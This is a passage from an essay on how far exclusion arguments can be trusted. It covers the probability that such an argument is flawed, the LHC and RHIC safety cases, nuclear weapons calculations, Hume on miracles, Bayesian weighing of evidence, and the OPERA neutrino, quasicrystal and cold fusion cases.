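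The long record had covered too few conditions, and the textbook explanation didn't specify how strong a reagent would be needed. Bartlett's comparison of energies indicated the strength required, and it also gives a better reason for doubt about neon, a lighter noble gas. Removing an electron from neon takes 21.6 eV, so a reagent like Bartlett's would be far too weak.

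## How confident can an exclusion argument make us?

An exclusion argument can look sound and still contain a mistake that almost nobody has noticed, as von Neumann's proof did for three decades. Our confidence in its conclusion should therefore depend on how likely such a mistake is, and on how likely the excluded possibility would be if the argument did contain a mistake.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

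Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to combine these two probabilities. They were writing about catastrophes that scientists had calculated to be extremely unlikely, but the reasoning applies to exclusion arguments generally. Let X be the event in question and A the statement that the argument is sound. The rules of probability then give

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

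where P(X|A) is the probability of X if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is its probability if the argument is flawed. Scientists who calculate that an event has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening have estimated only P(X|A). If they conclude that the event is impossible, they have set P(X|A) to zero, which removes the first term but leaves the second.

Suppose an argument gives X a probability of one in a billion, the chance that the argument is flawed is one in a thousand, and the chance of X if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The probability that the argument is sound and X happens is 10⁻⁹ × 0.999, or just under one in a billion. The probability that the argument is flawed and X happens is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument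 is flawed. If X did happen, the probability that the argument had been flawed would be about 99.9 per cent, by Bayes' rule.

The last of the three numbers is usually the hardest to estimate, and the result depends heavily on it. The table varies it while keeping the other two fixed.

| P(X\|not A) | Contribution from a flawed argument | Total P(X) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | about 1 in 2,000 |
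| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 10⁻⁹ | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 10⁻¹² | about 1 in a billion |

In the bottom row, the original estimate is about right even though the argument is no more reliable than in the top row, because something other than the argument makes X unlikely.

Ord and colleagues used retractions to roughly estimate P(not A). One analysis of a large database of biomedical papers found that journals had retracted about 6 per 100,000. It estimated that the rate would be between 1 and 10 per 1,000 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious mistakes never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of flawed papers could be higher. But some retractions are for misconduct, and physics may have fewer errors than biomedicine. These figures make an error rate of one in a billion very hard to believe, though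 they don't give the rate for any particular exclusion argument.

### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues distinguish three places where an argument can fail. The *theory* is the general background knowledge, such as Newton's law of gravity. The *model* applies the theory to a particular case. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, for example, astronomers must decide which other planets to include and what masses and velocities to use. The *calculation* then derives a result from the model. If T, M and C mean that the theory is adequate, the model is adequate and the calculation is correct, then

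P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

"Adequate" here means accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's law is strictly false, but it is adequate for most asteroids.

This division fits the four premises of an exclusion argument fairly well. A theory fails when the principle is false or does not hold under the relevant conditions. A model fails when someone misdescribes the claimed thing or overlooks another route to it. An observer who ignored the air around James Cox's clock would have made this kind of error. Calculation errors are separate, because someone can make a mistake in deriving the conclusion even when all four premises are true.

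Such slips are common even when people try hard to avoid them. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. Studies of hospitals suggest that about 1 to 2 per cent of drug administrations involve a wrong dose. Ord and colleagues assume that risk analysts are more careful than this, but not by many orders of magnitude, and suggest one error per thousand simple calculations as a reasonable guess. Checking by other people helps, but it can be slow. A bug in a search routine in the standard Java software libraries went unnoticed for nine years because it caused trouble only with very large lists.

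Theories and models are harder to check in this way, because people who share a background assumption may all repeat the same mistake. For example, biologists counted 48 human chromosomes instead of 46 for more than thirty years.

### The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider

Before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started operating at CERN, some people feared that it might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists responded with an exclusion argument whose strengths and gaps are unusually well documented.

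The simplest version appeals to cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been hitting the Earth since it formed. The LHC was designed to collide protons head-on with a combined energy of 14 trillion electron volts (1.4 × 10¹³ eV). A cosmic-ray proton needs about 10¹⁷ eV to collide as violently with a proton at rest, because most of its energy goes into the forward motion of the products. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays of at least this energy have struck the Earth. Each of the collider's two main detectors was expected to record about 10¹⁷ collisions over its lifetime, so cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth, and about a billion on the Sun.

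There is a gap in this argument. The products of a cosmic-ray collision keep moving at nearly the speed of light, and a black hole among them might pass straight through the Earth. Those made in a collider move more slowly, so a few might stay. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, dealt with this by a series of arguments, each of which assumes that the previous one has failed:

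1. A black hole this small should disappear almost at once. Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes lose energy by radiation, and general quantum principles also imply that a heavy object will decay into lighter ones unless a conservation law prevents it. The expected lifetime is about 10⁻²⁷ seconds.
2. If such black holes did not decay, most would carry an electric charge, because they form from charged quarks. Matter slows charged particles in a well-understood way. The Earth would stop black holes with masses up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun would stop heavier ones. Both would have collected them for billions of years without harm.
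3. If the black holes also lost their charge, only gravity would slow them, and neither the Earth nor the Sun could be relied on to stop them. The question is then how fast a trapped one would grow.

The third case depends on the size of hidden extra dimensions of space. According to ordinary general relativity, gravity between particles is much too weak for the LHC to make black holes. In the speculative theories that allow them, gravity becomes stronger below a certain distance, the crossover radius. If that radius is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would take longer than the natural lifetime of the solar system to grow to a significant size. If the radius is larger, growth could be faster, but cosmic rays striking white dwarfs, the dense remnants of dead stars, would then have produced black holes that destroyed them. Many white dwarfs are at least a billion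 years old, and their survival rules out stable black holes of this kind for any crossover radius above about 1.5 nanometres. The two results overlap and together cover every radius.

Giddings and Mangano also considered neutron stars, which are even denser. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the dispute, explains that their strong magnetic fields could slow incoming cosmic rays too much for the comparison to work. Many white dwarfs have the same problem, so this part of the argument relies mainly on eight observed white dwarfs with suitable masses, ages and magnetic fields.

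Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". Ellis and colleagues, writing for CERN, went slightly further, saying that such black holes presented "no conceivable danger". Neither paper gave a probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. That may be a fair figure for P(X|A), but P(X) can be that low only if P(X|not A)P(not A) is also below 10⁻⁴⁰, and nobody has shown anything close to that.

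Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for using several arguments, which they thought were much stronger together than any one alone. But they said the safety report "should not be the final word", because nobody had estimated how likely the whole case was to be flawed, or how likely a disaster would be if the case was flawed.

### Independent arguments and shared assumptions

A second argument helps because the conclusion loses its support only if both fail. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

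Suppose that both arguments rely on the same assumption, which has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being false. They will then fail together at least that often. Adding the second argument reduces the chance of total failure from one in a thousand to about one in ten thousand, but more arguments that use the same assumption could not reduce it below one in ten thousand. That would take an argument that doesn't rely on the assumption, or better evidence that the assumption is true.

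The collider arguments share several assumptions. Every comparison with cosmic rays uses special relativity to convert between a moving proton hitting a stationary one and two protons colliding head-on. The calculations for the Earth, the Sun and the white dwarfs also use overlapping measurements of cosmic rays. These foundations are well tested, but counting each star as separate evidence would exaggerate the support. Mangano was also in the five-member group that wrote CERN's safety report, so the report's agreement with his earlier paper was not a fully independent check.

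However, a shared principle makes the safety case stronger in one respect. Giddings and Mangano point out that a black hole would normally lose its charge through a quantum process similar to the one behind Hawking radiation. If physicists are wrong about that kind of process, black holes might survive, but they would probably also stay charged, and the Earth and Sun would have trapped them. To be dangerous, black holes would have to lose their charge but not emit Hawking radiation, and nobody has a consistent theory in which that happens.

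The safety argument for an earlier collider shows how a hidden assumption can survive expert review. In 1999 physicists considered whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) could produce a *strangelet*, a hypothetical clump of matter that might convert the Earth into more of itself. They reasoned that cosmic rays colliding in space would also make strangelets, that some of these would slow down and end up in new stars, and that the stars would then explode. They used the observed number of exploding stars to put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. But Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the argument. If each step had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of being wrong, more than a million times the estimated risk.

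In 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a problem with arguments that infer safety from the Earth's survival. Anyone who asks how likely a catastrophe is lives on a planet that has survived, however rare such planets are, so our own survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The white-dwarf argument largely avoids this problem, because we could still exist and notice if distant white dwarfs had been destroyed.

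### Two weapons calculations

Two calculations by physicists in the American nuclear weapons programme show how well exclusion arguments work in practice. One showed that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, and the other predicted the size of an explosion.

During the planning of the first atomic bomb, Edward Teller suggested that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air, the reaction could spread across the planet. Nautilus reports that Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, told an interviewer in 1982, "I didn't believe it from the first minute." He had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations.

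In August 1946, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the case against ignition in a Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. They compared the energy fusion would add to hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. If the losses are always larger, the reaction dies out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they made the most dangerous assumption wherever they were uncertain. They supposed that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they touched and that every reaction would release 17.7 million electron volts, the most they thought possible.

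Even so, the losses were larger at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell as the air got hotter and was only about 1.6 at over a hundred billion degrees. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes that figure from the report's abstract. According to another part of the abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, such temperatures would require bombs of more than 1,000 cubic metres, far larger than any then under consideration. At that size, a further effect, in which electrons pass energy to light, would increase the losses.

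The safety factor was only 1.6, but it was calculated for conditions that no bomb could create, using reaction rates that were probably much too high. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still allowed for the distant possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way. Because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, they called further work "highly desirable".

Bethe (1946) reached the same conclusion with a different argument. He estimated that a bomb would heat the surrounding air or water to about a million degrees, compared with about 20 million at the centre of an ordinary star. Even there, carbon nuclei take millions of years to react with protons, which is at least 10¹⁴ times slower than an explosion. He also observed that stars contain all the elements abundant in air and water, and would have burned them up already if they reacted easily. But he treated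 this only as supplementary evidence, because physicists' estimates of the temperatures inside stars also depended on theory.

The conclusion was right, since much larger bombs did not ignite the atmosphere. In 1979, two physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory calculated what it would take to ignite the oceans. The water would need about twenty times its actual concentration of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and the bomb would need a yield of 20 million megatons, compared with about 50 megatons for the largest bomb ever tested.

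The second calculation was wrong. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. The predicted yield was five to six megatons according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, or six to seven according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. The actual yield was 15 megatons. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and contaminated nearby islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

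The bomb's fuel was a compound of lithium and deuterium. About 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6, which absorbs a neutron to produce tritium, another heavy form of hydrogen. Tritium fuses readily with deuterium and releases a great deal of energy. On the standard account, the designers treated the other 60 per cent, lithium-7, as inert. But as Bates and Chadwick (2024) explain in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, neutrons with enough energy can also make tritium from lithium-7, and the explosion produced plenty of them. The same mistaken assumption also made the prediction for another bomb in the series, Castle Romeo, far lower than its actual yield of 11 megatons.

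Ord and colleagues classify Castle Bravo as a failure of the model. The designers understood the general theory of nuclear reactions, but they had in effect excluded a contribution from lithium-7 without good enough grounds. In the atmosphere report, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated an upper limit and replaced unknown quantities with the worst plausible values, so they could be wrong about many details and still reach the right conclusion. The designers of Castle Bravo were instead trying to predict the yield itself, and omitting a reaction made their prediction wrong by a factor of more than two. An upper limit that allowed all the lithium to react would not have depended on their assumption about lithium-7.

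### If the argument fails

Doubts about an argument that X is extremely improbable should raise our estimate of X's probability. Ord and colleagues accept that a flaw in the argument could move an ordinary estimate, such as 10 per cent, either way. But an estimate of one in a billion can fall only very slightly, while it could rise a great deal. By the same reasoning, doubts about an argument that X is almost certain should lower our estimate.

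*Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point with an election forecast. Suppose a statistical model gives the incumbent 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning. That is the confidence *inside* the argument. The confidence *outside* it must also allow for programming errors, bad data and someone accidentally swapping the candidates' names. If the model turns out to be worthless, we should return to the probability we would have given without it, which is about 50 per cent in the post's example.

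This suggests a way to estimate P(X|not A). If a failed argument leaves us where we started, P(X|not A) is roughly the probability we gave X before hearing it. After hearing an argument that X is impossible, we should then multiply that earlier probability by P(not A). If the argument has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, it can make X at most about a hundred times less likely, however small the probability it gives. The post criticises people who put the chance of the LHC destroying the world at about 10⁻²⁵ based on the simple cosmic-ray argument, which had the gap that Giddings and Mangano later had to close.

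The post's most extreme example is a creationist calculation that a living cell had a 1 in 10⁴⁴⁷⁸²⁹⁶ probability of forming by chance. The arithmetic may be correct for a cell whose proteins all come together at random in a single step, but biologists don't claim that cells arose that way. The calculation therefore can't rule out their account, however small the probability it gives.

But doubt about an argument doesn't always raise the probability of X. In a fair lottery with a billion players, Bob's chance of winning is one in a billion. The lottery may be rigged, but without any reason to think it favours Bob, his chance stays about the same. Others on the forum have objected that a minimum level of doubt needs justification as much as any other belief. Physicists can calculate that the atoms in a marble statue are extremely unlikely to move together and make its arm wave. Surveys showing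 that people are often overconfident would not justify raising that probability to 1 per cent.

These objections are correct, and they are consistent with the formula. If the statue calculation were mistaken, everything else we know about statues would still make P(X|not A) tiny. The flaw in the RHIC argument did not make disaster likely either. After correcting for it, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from colliders below 10⁻¹² per year, which was lower than the original estimate.

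For the LHC, Ord and colleagues thought it would be overly bold to put P(X|not A) below about 0.15 per cent without a substantial argument. Much of that argument already exists. For a disaster to happen, gravity would have to be far stronger at short distances than anyone has observed, and black holes would have to form, fail to decay, lose their charge, stay in the Earth and grow quickly. A mistake about white dwarfs would not make any of these conditions more likely. But a single surprising discovery about gravity could affect several of them at once, so we can't simply multiply their separate probabilities. A figure well below 0.15 per cent seems reasonable, but the argument doesn't justify anything near 10⁻⁴⁰. Years of safe operation don't settle the matter, because we would almost certainly have seen them whether the risk was one in ten million or one in a trillion.

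Ord and colleagues also apply their method to their own argument. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and we should accept a published estimate of one in a billion, and a 10 per cent chance that one in a million is the better figure. The combined estimate is then 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is still about a hundred times the published figure.

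### How the stakes change the confidence required

The stakes do not affect how likely X is, but they do affect how small its probability must be before we can safely ignore it. If X would cause a loss L, and the largest expected loss we are willing to accept is C, then we need

P(X) < C/L

Ord and colleagues illustrate this with the LHC. Destroying the Earth in 2008 would have killed at least 6.5 billion people. If society were willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths for the collider's results, the probability of disaster would have to be below 1,000 divided by 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety case had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being flawed, P(X|not A) would have to be below 0.15 per cent, which is where that figure comes from. They chose the numbers only for illustration. A lower limit on acceptable deaths, or any value placed on future generations, would make the requirement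 stricter.

A patent examiner needs much less confidence to reject a perpetual motion machine. A wrong decision would delay a valuable invention, but the inventor could return with a working model. A one-in-a-thousand chance of error would therefore be acceptable, although conservation of energy makes the actual chance far smaller.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) takes its title from the principle that the worse a possible outcome is, the lower the probability that should prompt us to act. It compares warnings about AI with those the engineer Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues gave before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. NASA had no large statistical trials from which to calculate the risk, but it had to decide whether to launch. When a decision cannot wait, people have to use rough probabilities based on expert judgement, because doing nothing also has consequences.

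An obvious objection is that this principle would forbid almost everything, since anyone can imagine a tiny chance of an enormous disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Ord and colleagues respond with the example of dropping a pencil. We can't completely rule out that dropping it would destroy the world, but with no plausible mechanism, it seems just as likely that *not* dropping it would do so, and the two risks cancel. The LHC was different because physicists had published theories in which it could make black holes, so there was at least a specific danger to examine. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that the problem does not arise for AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny.

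High stakes also justify more checks. Ord and colleagues recommend that others repeat the calculations independently, preferably using different theories and models. They also suggest appointing one team to assess the risk objectively and another to argue that the danger is real, with each criticising the other's work over several rounds. They think such methods could, in many cases, reduce the chance of error by several orders of magnitude.

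## What should a field do with evidence for something it excludes?

Even a strong exclusion argument could be wrong, and someone may eventually report seeing what it excludes. Specialists then have to decide whether to believe the report and whether to examine it. These decisions are separate because a report that is almost certainly false may still be worth some of their time.

### Hume's argument about miracles

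In *Of Miracles* (1748), the philosopher David Hume asked when testimony should convince us that something has violated a law of nature. People's experience has always agreed with the law, while the evidence for the miracle is the word of witnesses, whom we trust only because experience shows that people usually tell the truth. Hume therefore argued that if someone claims to have seen a dead man come back to life, we should believe it only if it would be "more miraculous" for the witness to be lying or mistaken than for the man to have revived.

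That much is sensible, but Hume also called uniform experience a "full proof" against any miracle, meaning an argument from experience that leaves no room for doubt. In *Hume's Abject Failure*, the philosopher of science John Earman takes this to mean that a long enough run without exceptions gives a law a probability of 1. An exception then has a probability of zero, and no amount of evidence can raise it. Physicists have observed enormous numbers of protons without seeing one decay, but they still pay for experiments to look for the decay, which would make no sense if they gave it a probability of zero.

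Hume saw part of the difficulty in the case of an Indian prince who had never experienced frost and refused to believe reports of it. Hume thought the prince was right to demand very strong testimony, but that such testimony could have convinced him, because his rule about water was based only on warm climates. Earman replies that every law goes beyond the cases people have observed. If that is a reason for the prince to keep an open mind, it is also a reason not to give any law a probability of exactly 1.

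Richard Price, a minister and mathematician who had arranged the publication of Thomas Bayes's work on probability, answered Hume in 1767. He argued that even after a solid object has landed on the same face a million times in a row, it is only probable that it will do so again. A rule that later writers derived from Bayes's assumptions puts the probability at 1,000,001/1,000,002, leaving about one chance in a million of an exception. Price was arguably too cautious, since on the same assumptions the probability that the object will *always* land that way stays at zero, however many times it has done so. Earman thinks we may give a law some positive probability at the start, so that evidence can raise that probability close to 1.

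Price also pointed out that we accept very improbable things on slight testimony all the time. As *The True Title of Bayes's Essay* (2013) explains, he argued that Hume had underestimated what several independent witnesses can establish, even if each is fallible. Hume wrote to Price that this way of putting the matter was "new and plausible and ingenious, and perhaps solid". In early editions of his essay, Hume had claimed that no testimony for a miracle "can ever possibly" amount to a probability, but in the 1768 edition he changed this to "has ever". Earman raises the possibility that Price prompted the change, but finds the evidence unclear.

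### Prior odds and likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule makes the weighing exact. Let X be the excluded event and E the report or measurement that seems to show it. Then

P(X|E) / P(not X|E) = [P(X) / P(not X)] × [P(E|X) / P(E|not X)]

The left side is the *posterior odds*, the odds on X after the report. The first bracket is the *prior odds*, the odds given everything we knew before the report. The last bracket is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the report if X is true divided by its probability if X is false.

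Price claimed that if a witness is right nine times out of ten and has no wish to deceive, we can be 90 per cent confident in what they report, however improbable it was beforehand. Earman shows that this is true only in some cases, using two examples that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had analysed.

Suppose such a witness announces that ticket 79 has won a lottery with a million tickets. The prior odds that 79 won are 1 to 999,999. If 79 did win, the witness says so with probability 0.9. If another ticket won, the witness says 79 only by misreading the number and happening to pick 79 from the 999,999 wrong numbers, which has probability 0.1/999,999. The likelihood ratio is about nine million, so the posterior odds are 9 to 1, as Price said.

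Suppose the same witness watches someone draw a ball from an urn with one white ball and 999 black ones, and reports that the ball is white. The prior odds are 1 to 999, but the likelihood ratio is only 0.9/0.1, or 9. The posterior odds are 1 to 111, so the report is probably false. The witness makes mistakes as often as before, but every mistake about a black ball produces the same report, "white".

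Earman thinks reports of miracles could resemble either example, depending on the details. Measurements that seem to break a physical law are usually more like the urn, because many different mistakes would produce the same surprising result. For instance, any unnoticed delay in the right part of a timing system will make a particle seem to have travelled too fast.

Hume's maxim survives as the rule that a report makes X more likely than not only if its likelihood ratio exceeds the prior odds against X. *A Bayesian proof of a humean principle* (Gillies, 1991) derives a similar version from the rules of probability. Earman objects that the maxim, properly read, is close to a tautology. *Earman on Hume on Miracles* (Millican, 2013) calls Earman's attack "abusive and merciless" and defends Hume's essay as much better than Earman allows, while accepting that it has significant flaws. Even if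 the maxim is nearly a tautology, it is useful because people impressed by a witness often forget to ask how likely the same report would be if nothing unusual had happened. Hume's "full proof" does not survive, because it would set the prior odds for X to zero.

### The effect of unnoticed errors

Let e be the probability that, if X is false, an unnoticed mistake will produce a report like E anyway. Then P(E|not X) is at least e, and since P(E|X) cannot be more than 1,

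P(E|X) / P(E|not X) ≤ 1/e

If e is one in a hundred, the report can multiply the odds on X by at most a hundred. Collecting more data with the same apparatus reduces random error but does nothing about a faulty instrument, so it doesn't raise this limit. (The chance that the theoretical argument against X is flawed works the other way, by keeping the prior odds from falling too low.)

Independent reports can together exceed the limit because their likelihood ratios multiply. Three experiments with a ratio of 100 each give a combined ratio of a million. Charles Babbage used this point against Hume in 1838. Earman shows that the witnesses don't need to be right most of the time, as long as each is more likely to report X if it happened than if it didn't, by a margin that doesn't shrink toward zero as witnesses are added. But the witnesses must be independent, and often they aren't. Many people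 who say aliens abducted them describe their captors similarly, which Earman takes as evidence of the influence of television and other media.

### The OPERA neutrinos

OPERA, a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, recorded neutrinos from a beam that travelled through the rock from CERN, about 730 kilometres away. Light would cover that distance in about 2.4 milliseconds. In September 2011, Adam, Agafonova and colleagues reported in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS* that the neutrinos arrived 60.7 nanoseconds sooner than that, and so travelled faster than light by about 25 parts in a million.

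The combined uncertainty was about 10 nanoseconds, so the effect was significant at 6.0 standard deviations. If the group had estimated all its errors correctly, chance would produce an effect that large only about once in a billion tries. The group did not claim to have refuted relativity, and said it would keep looking for unknown systematic effects, which are errors that shift every measurement the same way.

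There was also direct evidence against the result. In 1987 detectors had recorded neutrinos from an exploding star at almost the same time as its light arrived, after a journey of about 168,000 years. Their speed differed from that of light by less than two parts in a billion. If they had travelled as fast as OPERA's neutrinos seemed to, they would have arrived about four years before the light. But they had less than a thousandth of the energy of OPERA's neutrinos, so an effect that grew with energy was still conceivable.

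The table shows the highest posterior odds that the OPERA result could justify for some illustrative priors.

| Prior odds on X | If chance is the only source of error | If e is 1 in 1,000 | If e is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 1,000,000 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 10 |
| 1 to 1 million | 1,000 to 1 | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 10,000 |
| 1 to 1 billion | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 million | 1 to 10 million |

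Someone who initially gave a one-in-a-million chance that neutrinos travel faster than light would have become almost certain of it by looking only at the claimed significance. If they had also allowed a 1 per cent chance of an unnoticed error, they would have put the odds at no better than 1 to 10,000. One per cent was a reasonable estimate, because the timing relied on about ten separately measured delays in cables, clocks and electronics.

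Later in 2011 the group repeated the measurement with a different beam. In the original run each burst of protons at CERN lasted 10.5 microseconds, so nobody could tell which part of the burst had produced a given neutrino, and the group had to compare the overall timing of protons and neutrinos statistically. The new beam came in pulses of a few nanoseconds. The neutrinos still seemed to arrive about 62 nanoseconds early. This showed that the statistical method had not caused the early result, but the new test used the same clocks and cable.

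In December 2011 the group found that a timing signal was taking 73 nanoseconds too long to travel from the surface to OPERA's main clock through an 8.3-kilometre optical fibre. By February they had traced the delay to a loose connector. It let through less light, so the electronics took longer to register each pulse. OPERA's clock therefore ran late and the neutrinos seemed early. A clock oscillator that ran slightly too fast had partly offset the error.

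A neighbouring detector provided an independent check. Some cosmic-ray particles pass through both detectors, and the difference between the times the two recorded had jumped in August 2008 and jumped back in December 2011. The size of the jump, 73 ± 9 nanoseconds, matched the fault, and its dates showed that the fault had affected every neutrino in the study. In the corrected paper, Adam and colleagues report that the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early, with a random error of about 7 and a systematic error of about 8, which is consistent with the speed of light.

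Antonello, Aprili and colleagues had meanwhile timed seven neutrinos from the same beam with a separate detector and found that they travelled at the speed of light (*Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector at the CNGS*, 2012). These seven events were more useful than thousands more from OPERA would have been, because they came from different equipment.

Physicists were justified in disbelieving the original result without being able to identify the connector as the cause. Hume had made the same point about a story that holy oil had restored a man's missing leg. He praised Cardinal de Retz for rejecting the story without first working out how the witnesses had gone wrong.

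### Quasicrystals

In April 1982 Dan Shechtman, a materials scientist at the US National Bureau of Standards, passed a beam of electrons through a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese. The electrons formed a pattern of sharp spots that looked the same after every tenth of a turn. Other views of the alloy showed that it had fivefold symmetry, which a theorem seemed to forbid.

The theorem concerns structures that repeat at regular intervals, like a three-dimensional wallpaper. Every repeat is a whole-number combination of three basic steps. A rotation that leaves the structure unchanged must turn each basic step into another whole-number combination, so we can write the rotation as a three-by-three table of whole numbers. The numbers on the table's diagonal therefore add up to a whole number. For a rotation through an angle θ, that sum is always 1 + 2 cos θ, so 2 cos θ must be a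 whole number. Only turns of 60, 90, 120, 180 and 360 degrees satisfy this. A fifth of a turn, or 72 degrees, is ruled out because 2 cos 72° is about 0.618.

The proof is correct, and Shechtman's alloy does not contradict it, because the alloy's structure does not repeat at regular intervals. Crystallographers had assumed that only repeating structures could produce sharp spots, but this was not part of the theorem. In the 1970s the mathematician Roger Penrose had found tiles that cover a plane in an orderly pattern that never repeats. In 1984 the physicists Dov Levine and Paul Steinhardt showed that a three-dimensional version would give sharp spots like Shechtman's, and called such materials *quasicrystals*. The exclusion argument failed at its third premise, because the alloy did not fall under the principle.

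Shechtman's group leader asked him to leave the group, and a journal rejected his first paper. After a second paper appeared in November 1984, his best-known critic was Linus Pauling, whose expertise was in chemistry and X-ray crystallography rather than electron microscopy. Pauling argued that the alloy consisted of ordinary cubic crystals that had grown together at different angles, which is called twinning. His objection was reasonable because twinning can produce false fivefold patterns. In terms of Bayes' rule, Pauling was proposing a specific source for e.

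Pauling's explanation was also testable. If he was right, a small enough region of the alloy would contain only one of the cubic crystals and give an ordinary pattern. Shechtman had looked for twins in 1982 and found none. By 1987 other researchers had grown quasicrystals large enough to study with X-rays, and the symmetry remained. Pauling kept proposing larger and more complicated repeating units until he died in 1994, but most crystallographers had accepted the discovery well before then. Shechtman won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2011.

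The critics' prior odds were far too low because they had misjudged what the theorem excluded. The evidence corrected this within a few years because anyone with the right equipment could make the alloy and see the pattern, and better samples gave clearer results.

### Cold fusion

In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a tabletop cell. They had passed a current through heavy water, using a palladium electrode that absorbed deuterium from the water. They reported more heat than they thought any chemical reaction could explain.

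Deuterium nuclei repel each other and fuse only if they come extremely close. The physicists Steven Koonin and Michael Nauenberg calculated a rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁶⁴ fusions per second for each molecule of deuterium gas. At that rate, cold deuterium with the mass of the Sun would produce about three fusions a year. Deuterium nuclei inside palladium are normally even further apart than in the gas.

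This calculation does not rule out an unknown way of bringing the nuclei together, but another objection applied whatever the mechanism. In every known experiment, about half of the fusions between deuterium nuclei release a neutron. Producing one watt of heat this way would release roughly a trillion neutrons per second, enough to kill anyone who stayed near the cell. Fleischmann and Pons reported about 40,000 per second, and critics soon showed that even this measurement was unreliable. John Huizenga, a nuclear chemist who helped lead a United States government review of the claim, later wrote that cold fusion would require three miracles: the fusion itself, the missing neutrons, and the absence of the gamma rays that should appear if the reaction produced ordinary helium instead.

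The prior odds were therefore very low, and the likelihood ratio was not high. The excess heat was a difference between much larger amounts of energy going in and out, so a small calibration error could produce it. Groups at Caltech, MIT and the Harwell laboratory in Britain tried to repeat the experiment within months and found nothing. Some laboratories reported positive results, but several withdrew them.

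A failed replication counts against a claim only to the extent that it was likely to succeed if the claim were true. Supporters of cold fusion argued that the critics had not packed enough deuterium into the palladium. They may have been right about some attempts, but this also meant that nobody, including the supporters, could say how to produce the effect reliably.

In 2015 Google began funding a group of about 30 researchers to re-examine cold fusion. In the group's 2019 *Nature* paper, Curtis Berlinguette and colleagues wrote that the early failures had in effect disqualified the subject from further study, perhaps prematurely. The group built better instruments for measuring heat and tested several versions of the claim, but found no evidence of cold fusion. They also found it extremely difficult to load palladium with as much deuterium as supporters considered necessary, so some conditions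 remained untested. The result should lower the odds of cold fusion further, but only a little for the conditions they could not reach. The project also produced useful findings about metals that absorb large amounts of hydrogen.

### Disbelief and refusal to examine

Whether to believe a claim depends only on its probability. Whether to examine it also depends on what an examination would cost and what it might achieve. If p is the probability that the claim is true, V the value of finding out that it is true, and c the cost of looking, then an examination is worthwhile on these grounds if

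pV > c

Even when p is tiny, V may be large enough to justify the work. Examining a claim can also be useful if the claim is false. OPERA's examination of its neutrino result, for example, exposed a fault in the detector. Most physicists disbelieved the result from the start, but many still thought it worth checking.

Hume wrote in a letter that a sensible man does not investigate every "silly tale of witches or hobgoblins or fairies", and that everyone he knew who had investigated nonsense ended up believing it. He also held that if people used a reported resurrection to support a new religion, that was reason enough to reject the report "without farther examination". Earman shares much of this disbelief. He says that hundreds of millions of witnesses would not convince him of alien abductions, though pieces of a flying saucer might. But he regards his doubts about such witnesses as a personal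 opinion that only detailed research into how they go wrong could establish.

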